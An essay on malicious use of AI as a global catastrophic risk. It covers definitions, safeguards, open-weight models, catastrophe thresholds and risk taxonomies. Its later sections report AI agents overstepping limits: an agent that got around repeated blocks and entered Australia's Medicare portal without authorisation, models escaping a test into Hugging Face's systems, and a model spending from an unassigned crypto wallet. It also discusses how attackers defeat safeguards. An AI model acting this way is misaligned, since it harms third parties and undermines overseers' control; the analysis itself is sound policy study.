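# Malicious use of artificial intelligence as a global catastrophic risk

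## What counts as malicious use of AI, and what counts as a global catastrophe?

The malicious use of artificial intelligence (MUAI) is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause harm. Examples include criminals cloning an executive's voice to order a bank transfer and state-backed hackers using a language model to write part of their malicious code. Much of the literature goes back to a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the workshop's findings and their own later research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which writers on the subject still regularly cite.

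Three claims recur in this literature. Many authors hold that malicious use of AI is a separate risk from accidents with AI and from its slower effects on work and society. Many also hold that researchers have studied it less than AI's benefits. The boldest claim is that terrorists could use AI to cause a global catastrophe. Judging these claims requires first settling what counts as malicious, who counts as a terrorist and how much damage makes a catastrophe, and the sources differ on all three.

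### Dual use, safeguards and open-weight models

Most of the present concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code and answering scientific questions. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in roughly this way. It is the second edition of a scientific review that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it.

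A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military purposes or, more broadly, both good and bad ends. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, because some tasks that take intelligence are harmless and others are not. They doubt that AI researchers could avoid the problem simply by choosing harmless topics. A program that searches software for security flaws helps both engineers trying to fix them and intruders trying to exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels can be much like one that delivers explosives. A general-purpose model is the extreme case, since its developer does not decide in advance what it is for. Such a model may have learned both the chemistry that a student needs for an exam and the chemistry that a poisoner needs, and the two overlap.

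The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals gave a well-known demonstration with a much narrower system, a model called MegaSyn that it used to propose molecules for new medicines. The company ordinarily steered the model away from toxic molecules, but in an experiment that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, the researchers reversed that preference. In under six hours the model listed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that it rated as more toxic. Evgeny Pashentsev, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian foreign ministry, called the molecules "optimal components of chemical and biological weapons" in *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, published by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting in 2024. That overstates the result, because the output was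 a list of predictions. The researchers made none of the substances, and turning a listed molecule into a weapon would take much more work. Still, they produced the list with their existing model and only had to change its goal.

Safeguards are measures that developers use to try to prevent harmful use. A developer usually combines several layers: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and checking accounts, which can mean blocking known offenders or reserving a sensitive product for vetted organisations. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They also find that deliberate attempts to get past safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

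Malicious use is hard to block partly because it depends on the user's purpose, while safeguards act on the text of a request. A request to find the weak point in a piece of software can read the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the defender too, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a central problem for policy on cyberattacks.

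How well safeguards hold also depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can log their requests, close an account or quickly tighten a filter. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and alter it. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and two models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

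Some arrangements fall in between. Some developers let customers train a model further for their own needs without releasing the weights. Others publish the weights under a licence that restricts their use, though a licence is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime. These restrictions are one reason "open-weight" and "open source" are not synonyms.

Open-weight models matter for malicious use because users can remove their safeguards far more easily than those of closed models, and no developer can see what users do with them afterwards. Release is also irreversible. A website can delete its copy of the weights, which will deter casual users, but other copies remain, and the developer cannot force a repaired version on people who already have the old one. Stolen weights would create the same problem with a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed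 theft of weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

The case for open weights is still serious. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open release lets people without that money study and adapt the result. Speakers of small languages can tune a model to their language, and organisations with confidential records can use one without sending them to an outside company. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that the developer missed. Because of these benefits, Bengio and colleagues discuss open-weight models in terms of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that many small increases can add up to a large one. At the start of 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the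 best closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that first appears behind a developer's safeguards may be available without them within about a year.

### How authors define malicious use

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely" to cover practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Because the definition requires intent, it excludes mass unemployment and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as companies that cut corners on safety to beat each other to market. It does not depend on whether the act is legal or who commits it, and surveillance and repression by authoritarian states are among their main examples. Attacks on AI systems also count, such as corrupting the data from which a system learns.

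The definition is wider than it first looks, because the authors say elsewhere in the same work that they mean outcomes that are harmful "from the victim's point of view". Read literally, that would include a police force's use of AI to track down a kidnapper, since the kidnapper's security suffers. The authors presumably did not intend this, and they admit that readers could apply different views of what is malicious to most of their analysis.

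In 2020, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. The report separates two things that Brundage and colleagues put together. In a malicious *use*, criminals employ AI to further an attack, for example by automating it. In a malicious *abuse*, they attack someone else's AI system, for example by hacking a smart home assistant. The distinction is useful to police and security staff, who need different defences in each situation. The report discusses criminals throughout, so it assumes intent and excludes lawful acts by governments.

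In *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Pashentsev (2021) called the malicious use of AI "an intentional antisocial action", whether explicit or implicit. His list of actors runs from individual criminals and terrorists to corrupt elements in government, financial and commercial firms, and the media. In the 2024 volume from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, he kept the definition and named "corrupt state institutions" and "powerful egoistic interest groups" among the actors. He and his co-authors focus mainly on psychological security, meaning the protection of people and institutions from harmful manipulation of their beliefs and emotions.

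"Antisocial" has an advantage over "criminal", because much manipulation is legal. But somebody has to decide what is antisocial, and the answer tends to follow their politics. In *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use*, Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko (2023) write that opponents of technological progress and human rights activists deliberately encourage public distrust of the face-recognition payment system on the Moscow metro. They class this as a threat to psychological security through malicious use of AI. (It belongs to the lowest of the three levels in Pashentsev's scheme, where AI need not be directly involved.) But the activists are objecting to AI, not using it maliciously. Ukraine has used American face-recognition software to identify possible spies and the dead, which Ukrainians would call self-defence, but the paper lists this software among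 the external risks to Russia.

Antinori (2025), in *Malicious use of Artificial Intelligence (MUAI)*, an Italian article that builds on Pashentsev, describes MUAI as the use of AI for ends that are harmful, unethical "and/or" unlawful, so an act can qualify on ethical grounds alone. Antinori includes hostile powers among the actors and counts attacks on AI systems as malicious use. Unlike the others, he explicitly exempts ethical hackers who use AI within legal limits to expose compromised systems.

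Bengio and colleagues give the shortest definition of malicious use in their glossary: "Using something, such as an AI system, to intentionally cause harm." They distinguish it from two other categories of risk, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warn that the categories overlap. For example, their discussion of manipulation, which falls under malicious use, also covers people who become dependent on AI companions that nobody designed to hurt them. They discuss states mostly as sponsors of hackers. Their definition does not cover someone who sabotages an AI model without using AI, yet they describe such sabotage in their pages on cyberattacks. They also cover only general-purpose AI, whereas Brundage and colleagues gave much of their attention to drones and other specialised machines.

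| Definition | Intent needed? | States covered? | Lawful acts covered? | Attacks on AI systems covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they aim to undermine someone's security | Yes |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Yes, as part of a criminal aim | Not as such | No | Yes, under the name "abuse" |
| Pashentsev | Yes | Yes | Yes, if antisocial | Yes, among his examples |
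| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes by the wording, though most examples are crimes | Not by the wording, but they discuss them |

Invented cases show where the differences between definitions matter. Suppose a fraud gang clones the voice of a company's finance director and phones a clerk to order a payment. Every definition covers this as malicious use. If the gang also fools the bank's automatic voice check, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol would record an abuse as well as a use, but nobody would dispute that the whole scheme is malicious.

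Suppose a government's propaganda unit uses a language model to write thousands of posts under invented names, praising the government to its own citizens, and national law permits it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol would not count this as malicious use, because it is not a crime. Brundage and colleagues would, since they list targeted propaganda among the threats to political security. The officials may sincerely believe they are protecting society, so the reference to the victim's point of view is useful here, because it stops the people who do the harm from defining it as harmless. On Pashentsev's definition, whether the use is malicious depends on whether one thinks the government is corrupt. Bengio and colleagues understand manipulation as influence on people who are not fully aware of it, which fits the use of invented names, but they concede that researchers disagree about how to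 tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

The hardest case is an insurgent who asks a chatbot how to repair a broken weapon. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a joint study by UNICRI and the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), distinguishes three terms that help classify it. Terrorists *use* a technology when they employ it for its intended purpose, such as talking to each other on a messaging app. They *misuse* it when they break its terms, such as by inciting violence on social media. *Malicious use* can be either of these and depends mainly on intent. The insurgent's question is therefore ordinary use if the provider permits questions about weapon repair, misuse if it does not, and malicious either way if he means to shoot people. The glossary definition of Bengio and colleagues is harder to apply, because the repair hurts no one until he fires the weapon. Under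 Pashentsev's wording, the answer depends largely on whether one regards the uprising as antisocial.

A hunter might type the same question as the insurgent. The chatbot receives the same words from both men, so a definition that depends on intent can't help a filter tell them apart. The answer may also make no difference. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the ability to do harm that a person gains from AI, beyond what they could do without it. If the insurgent has a repair manual or a friend who knows the weapon, his uplift is close to zero, however malicious his purpose.

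The definitions all include someone deliberately using AI to cause harm, and this is the most workable meaning of MUAI. It covers states, which a definition limited to crime would mostly miss, and harm is easier to establish than whether an act is antisocial. But this meaning is very broad. It includes both the insurgent's question and a plan to start an epidemic, so even a large number of cases is very weak evidence of how bad the worst of them could be.

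### Who counts as a terrorist?

The member states of the United Nations have never agreed on a comprehensive legal definition of terrorism. One of the main obstacles has been how to treat armed resistance to occupation. Definitions still share a common core, in which a terrorist is a non-state group or individual who uses violence against civilians for political, religious or ideological ends. By this definition, the insurgent is a terrorist if he attacks a market, but not if he only fights soldiers.

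The Global Terrorism Database, the largest public record of attacks, uses a broader definition of terrorism that includes threats of force as well as actual force, and economic and social goals as well as political and religious ones. It also excludes attacks by states, which matters for the claim about a global catastrophe. A government that used AI to help build a biological weapon would be engaged in malicious use of the gravest kind, but evidence about what that government could do would not apply to terrorists, who rarely have a state's laboratories, money or time.

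### How large is "catastrophic"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that gave the field its name. They described a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They gave examples of events that would and wouldn't qualify, but did not set an exact threshold between them. An event that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would be too small. An event that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped it.

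Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk. Bostrom uses the term for the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Not every global catastrophe is existential. With more than eight billion people alive, 10 million deaths would be about one person in 800, and the survivors would very likely be able to rebuild, as people did after the far deadlier influenza of 1918.

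AI companies and legislators have set much lower thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

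| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), too small | Not a global catastrophe | 10,000 dead | $10 billion in economic damage |
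| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), large enough | Global catastrophe | 10 million dead | $10 trillion in economic loss |

The figures that Bostrom and Ćirković accept as a global catastrophe are 200,000 times California's for people and 10,000 times California's for money. The gap for people is wider still, because California and OpenAI count injuries as well as deaths, while Bostrom and Ćirković count only deaths. OpenAI's figure for people is at least a thousand times smaller than Bostrom and Ćirković's, but its figure for money is only 10 to 100 times smaller. On these scales, a cyberattack that wrecked an economy but killed few people would therefore come much closer to a global catastrophe than an attack that killed several thousand people and left the economy intact.

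Past events that did not involve AI give a sense of the scale. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. That is about sixty times California's figure and within OpenAI's range, but less than a third of the number that Bostrom and Ćirković thought too small. NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, spread around the world and did about 10 billion dollars of damage, according to American officials. That is ten times the amount in SB 53 and the same amount that Bostrom and Ćirković considered insufficient. COVID-19 passed the higher marker, with 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate.

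These thresholds serve different purposes, so the lower ones aren't mistakes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's threshold helps the company decide which abilities call for stronger safeguards. If a legislature required companies to publish their plans only once 10 million deaths were at risk, it would act far too late. Readers get confused when they assume "catastrophic" means the same thing in every setting. A developer can truthfully say that its model poses a "catastrophic risk" under Californian law, and a newspaper can truthfully report this, even if nobody has evidence of a danger to the world as a whole.

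Besides its numerical thresholds, the Californian definition requires the harm to come from certain kinds of conduct. These are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The last need not involve a malicious person, so "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 can include malfunction as well as malicious use. The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information from a model that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, which resembles the reasoning about uplift.

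California's definition also requires a single incident, so voice-cloning fraud could cost the world many billions of dollars a year through thousands of separate thefts and never meet it. Bostrom and Ćirković set no such condition, and they give a pandemic that kills over several years as an example of a global catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a global catastrophic risk can exist even if the catastrophe has never happened. The absence of any AI-assisted attack with millions of victims therefore does not refute the claim about terrorists, but the argument for that claim has to rest on other evidence, such as what AI models can do in tests and what terrorists have wanted and tried to do. Frequent small harms are weak evidence either way. Ten thousand frauds of $100,000 each add up to a billion dollars, but they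 do not make it likely that someone will soon cause an epidemic.

All of these thresholds are defined by harm to people or economic loss. Damage to people's beliefs, or to their trust in elections and institutions, does not count until it causes deaths or economic loss, although the phrase "human well-being" in Bostrom and Ćirković's general description leaves some room for it. Writers on psychological security who call manipulation by AI a catastrophic danger must therefore also argue that altered beliefs could lead to something like a war or an economic collapse. Pashentsev does so in the 2024 volume, where he warns that control over public consciousness could suddenly destabilise a country or the international situation as a whole.

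## Is malicious use a risk of its own kind?

Researchers have classified the risks of AI in many ways, and most of their schemes include malicious use or a similar category. They disagree about which other categories to include and what counts as malicious use.

### How researchers sort AI risks

The simplest scheme divides AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. In 2019 the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which comes from AI changing the conditions under which people and states make decisions. For example, if better image analysis let one nuclear power find another's submarines, both might become quicker to fire in a crisis, even though no system had failed and nobody had misused one.

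The International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks has the most official backing of any scheme. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed four kinds of malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, disinformation, cyberattacks and dual-use science. Malfunctions included products that do not work as promised, biased decisions and the loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks included unemployment, market concentration, and problems with privacy and copyright.

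*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four categories, each with its own kind of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause. The "AI race", in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, has a structural cause. Organisational risks are accidents in the bodies that build and run AI. "Rogue AIs", systems whose own goals put them beyond control, have an internal cause.

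These categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of a model by malicious actors under organisational risks, because the developer failed to guard it. They discuss AI in cyberwarfare under the AI race, although a military cyberattack is deliberate harm by a state and so fits the usual definition of malicious use. They include people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) under malicious use. Such a person intends harm but does not choose each of the agent's actions.

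Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found existing categories "fairly subjective" and proposed describing each risk along seven dimensions instead. Malicious use is then one possible value on one dimension rather than a separate category. The table gives his values for CBRN weapons.

| Dimension | What it asks | Chin's answer for CBRN weapons |
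|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Yes |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the model's ability or from its failure? | Ability |
| Entity | Does the risk come from humans, AI or both? | Humans |
| Polarity | Does it involve one AI agent or several interacting? | One |
| Linearity | Does harm follow directly, or through feedback and cascades? | Directly |
| Reach | Does harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays with those involved |
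| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Direct effect |

The answer on reach is hard to accept, since the victims of a biological attack have no part in the activity that kills them. But the method has an advantage over sorting risks into categories, because a risk can share some features with malicious use and lack others.

Governments have not settled on one classification either. As Chin notes, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as "systemic" risks. The International AI Safety Report would class the first three mostly as malicious use and the fourth as malfunction. China's framework separates risks inherent in AI systems from risks in their application and has no separate heading for malicious use.

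### What changes when someone means harm

One argument for treating malicious use as a separate category is that attackers look for ways to make a system fail, whereas a worn engine part fails at a rate that does not depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If 100 harmful requests reach it at random, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it stops them all. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming each try is independent. The attacker can then reuse that wording or pass it on, and it will get past the filter nearly every time until the developer notices.

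Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may improve his odds by learning from each refusal, but the developer may also notice a run of suspicious requests and close his account. Developers can therefore infer very little from the figure of one in 1,000 about how the filter will perform against a determined person. They need tests in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards.

Malicious use and accidents also differ in how a model's obedience affects them. Much safety research aims to make models do what people ask, reliably and without side effects. Success would prevent many accidents, but it would also give a poisoner a more reliable assistant. In the MegaSyn experiment, the model did exactly what the researchers asked when it listed toxic molecules. Chin's competency dimension distinguishes the harm a model does by failing at something people want from the harm it does by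 succeeding at something they don't.

A well-trained model would refuse to help the poisoner, but it would then be following its developer's rules instead of simply obeying its user. Those rules protect the public only while they stay in place and the developer means well. A user can train them out of an open-weight model. A government that controls a developer could have them rewritten to allow censorship and mass surveillance, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as malicious uses. So work on obedience helps prevent misuse only if somebody also decides whom the model should obey and on which matters.

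The third difference is deterrence. The prospect of arrest may discourage a fraudster, but it has no effect on a faulty program. Chin also recommends different measures for intentional and unintentional risks. For intentional risks, he lists customer identity checks, detection and disruption of malicious use, stronger model security and government rules on dual-use technology. For unintentional risks, he lists clearer accountability and analysis of what caused each failure.

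This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the law can deter a developer even if it can't deter the developer's software. Hendrycks and colleagues want courts to hold developers liable for damage their systems cause, specifically as a remedy for malicious use. Penalties can therefore apply to both attackers and developers, though a court has to establish purpose for an attacker and usually a lack of care for a developer.

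### Does the category count old risks twice?

Sceptics can reply that AI-assisted attacks are not a new risk. Specialists in other fields already study deliberate epidemics, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. On this view, AI only makes these events more likely, as cheap laboratory equipment did, and listing malicious use of AI as a separate risk counts them twice.

The sceptics are largely right about the harms themselves. Chin's path to a biological attack starts with a model that has dangerous abilities, but any biosecurity specialist would recognise the later steps, the release of an agent and mass casualties. In 2025 he knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. Propaganda and surveillance are also older than AI.

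Adding risk estimates from different fields can count the same risk twice. Suppose a biosecurity specialist puts the chance of a deliberate epidemic in the next decade at 3 per cent, a third of which comes from attackers who would fail without AI. An AI specialist, working separately, puts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 per cent. Adding the two gives 4 per cent, although the total is still 3. Adding may be correct if the biosecurity specialist made her estimate before capable models existed and left them out. Published estimates often do not make clear whether they include AI-assisted attacks.

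But this is an objection to adding the categories together, and people often use overlapping categories without adding them. A health ministry counts deaths from smoking and deaths from lung cancer, though many people appear in both counts. The first count helps it set tobacco taxes and the second helps it plan hospitals. Malicious use of AI is likewise a category of causes, while biological attack is a category of events. The useful measure of malicious use is how much uplift AI gives to people attempting such attacks.

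Treating malicious use as a separate category also helps reveal a danger that specialists working apart could miss. One model may contain knowledge of chemistry, biology and computer security. If a thief stole its weights and removed the safeguards, the risks in all three fields could rise at once. Three specialists would each see a modest increase in their own field, and none of them would be responsible for securing the developer's computers. Likewise, one check on who is using a model can reduce several risks together.

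### The Medicare portal incident

Another objection is that misuse and malfunction become hard to distinguish when AI agents cause harm that nobody told them to cause. An incident in Australia in June 2026 is a good test of this objection.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a press conference in New York on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026) that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine online. The agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, and gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal, a public website with data on Australia's national health insurance. It opened public and non-public files there and wrote files to the internal server.

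Emails later tabled in parliament gave more details, which Information Age reported in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It entered the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or set up continuing access.

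OpenAI was slow to report the intrusion. Its security team had documented it by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, and then used an address meant for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. OpenAI apologised later that month. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) described the access as unauthorised and said it happened during internal training and evaluation.

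If a person had broken into the portal in the same way, everyone would have called it hacking. A journalist at the press conference asked whether a state or someone else was behind the agent. The question was sensible, because a break-in can look much the same to the victim whether or not anyone ordered it. The evidence so far suggests that nobody ordered this one. The researchers wanted spending figures, and the agent broke in to get them.

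"Malfunction" is an awkward word for this. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, used it for a similar case, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither system broke down in the ordinary sense. The Medicare agent caused trouble because it was good at getting past obstacles. On Chin's dimensions, no human intended the incident, but it came from the model's ability rather than a lack of it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, it could count as a rogue AI risk because of the agent's behaviour, or as an organisational risk because OpenAI gave a model without the usual safeguards access to the live internet.

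Other cases make the distinction even harder to draw. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. All were examples of misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does things its developer neither authorised nor wanted. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A court would probably treat similar notes by a person as evidence of intent.

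The usual definition of a malicious user covers only people, groups and states. There is a practical reason not to extend it to such an agent, because the two cases call for different responses. After these incidents, OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, extended its monitoring and changed how it grades their behaviour. These measures fix a system and the way a company runs it. If a customer had ordered the break-in, the obvious steps would have been to close the customer's account and call the police.

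The incident does weaken one argument for treating malicious use as its own category. An agent that looks for another way in when it is blocked is behaving like an attacker, so a failure rate measured without an adversary is misleading in that case too. Developers need hostile testing whether a criminal or their own model is searching for gaps in their defences. The arguments from obedience and deterrence hold up better. More faithful obedience to the researchers' wishes would have prevented the Medicare intrusion, but the same obedience to a customer who wanted an intrusion would only have helped that customer.

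Recklessness is harder to classify than malfunction or malicious use. Three people might send an agent after the same spending figures. The first asks for published data, and the agent breaks into a server without his knowledge. The second tells it to steal the non-public files. The third tells it to get the figures whatever it takes, and ignores a warning that it is about to bypass a login. The first case is a malfunction, the second is malicious use, and the third is reckless and falls between them. A few such cases don't erase the distinction between malfunction and malicious use. Criminal law has long treated recklessness as a degree of fault between carelessness and intent, and there is no reason AI policy can't do the same.

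### What the category is useful for

Australia's response shows why it helps to have more than one category ready. In the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, officials from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for a novel incident of this kind. Because staff were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on. The officials also expected AI to change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks, and wanted the agencies already responsible for each hazard to reassess their plans. This is a sound way to avoid double counting, because it updates existing estimates instead of adding a new one.

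The category also helps decide whom to hold responsible. Albanese's government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such an offence would suit a developer that took too little care, but the ordinary law against hacking would be a better fit for someone who used an agent to break in on purpose.

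Above all, assessing the risk of malicious use requires different evidence from assessing the risk that an AI will cause harm unprompted. To estimate how often an agent will break into servers unprompted, a developer can run it many times on harmless tasks and count the break-ins. Such runs can't show how likely it is that someone will use a model to start an epidemic, because that depends on how many people want to, whether they can get hold of the model, what else they would need and how much the model would help. Even a model that could give expert help with a weapon adds nothing to the risk of an attack unless someone with access to it wants to carry one out, though a single capable group could be enough to make the added risk large.

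## Has malicious use been studied less than AI's benefits, and why?

Most authors who say that malicious use has been studied much less than AI's benefits give no figures for this. If they are right, the danger could be much larger or much smaller than people think.

### Where the claim comes from

Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, called malicious use "a much less studied area" than AI's positive applications. They said it deserved special attention because its effects could be catastrophic worldwide. They did not count publications on either subject. Their closest evidence was a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy, which explains why people would want to study the benefits but doesn't show how many did. They also cited a poll in which 82 per cent of security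 experts feared malicious use of AI against their own company, and the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, so the subject had already received some attention, though not much.

Two senior United Nations officials made similar claims in their forewords to the 2021 study by UNICRI and UNCCT. Vladimir Voronkov, head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, wrote that research on malicious use was "still in its infancy". Antonia Marie De Meo, the director of UNICRI, called the dark side of AI "underexplored". Officials use forewords to explain why a report is needed, so these statements are weak evidence of a research gap. The study itself relied mainly on published sources and an online meeting of 27 experts. It also cited a survey of 301 business leaders and academics, who worried more about AI in the wrong hands than about bias or unemployment. The survey measured concern, which can be high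 whether or not much research exists.

In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*, a study for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Wells (2024) made the narrower complaint that few analyses put the dangers of terrorists using AI in context, for instance by asking what terrorists could already do by other means. ChatGPT had been public for 16 months by then, and people had already warned that terrorists might use such tools to groom young people or make biological weapons. More papers that only repeated these warnings would not address Wells's complaint.

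The best support for the claim, at least for terrorism, comes from a systematic review, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism*. The reviewers searched five databases and Google Scholar for work on terrorists' use of AI and found only 28 sources that met their criteria, though that number depends on how strict the criteria were. Other scholars had already reviewed the research on AI for counter-terrorism, the beneficial side of the same subject. This is close to the comparison that Bazarkina and Pashentsev needed.

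Even fewer people had written about whether terrorists could destroy humanity. Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorism at the University at Albany, co-wrote a 2023 article on the question. He told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that "no one has really taken this topic seriously". He described his own article as largely a thought experiment.

### What counts of papers can show

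The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, has published the broadest count of AI safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 were published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole was growing too. An earlier ETO count, for 2017 to 2022, also came to 2 per cent.

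The figures of 2 and 98 per cent do not show how researchers divide their effort between AI's dangers and its benefits. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that there is no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so the staff had to write their own, and they made it very broad. The notable groups of papers listed in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* dealt with topics such as fairness, gender bias, explaining a model's decisions and data poisoning. Of these, only data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from, clearly involves an attacker.

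Narrower definitions of AI safety can leave out malicious use altogether. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ETO's parent organisation, described AI safety in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* as mainly technical research on avoiding "unintended AI behavior". That definition need not include a model that obeys a malicious user.

The remaining 98 per cent is not research on benefits either. A faster way to train image-recognition models could help a radiologist or a secret police force, and its inventors may have studied neither use. ETO also leaves out unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* raised the omission of unpublished research in 2024, since companies do much of their safety work while building products.

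Newer counts cover fewer papers but sort them into narrower categories. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify papers by title and abstract, drawing on ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used much the same method on papers from three large machine-learning conferences. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in papers from a similar group of conferences.

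| Count | Papers examined | Share on safety | What it found on malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% | No separate figure |
| Silva | 69,290, from 2020 to 2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 | 11 on testing for dangerous abilities, 1 on biological risk |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794, from 2019 to 2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 | 55 on testing for dangerous abilities, 3 on biological risk |
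| Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 18,000 in 2025 alone | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 | Third most studied of five areas, well behind the first two |

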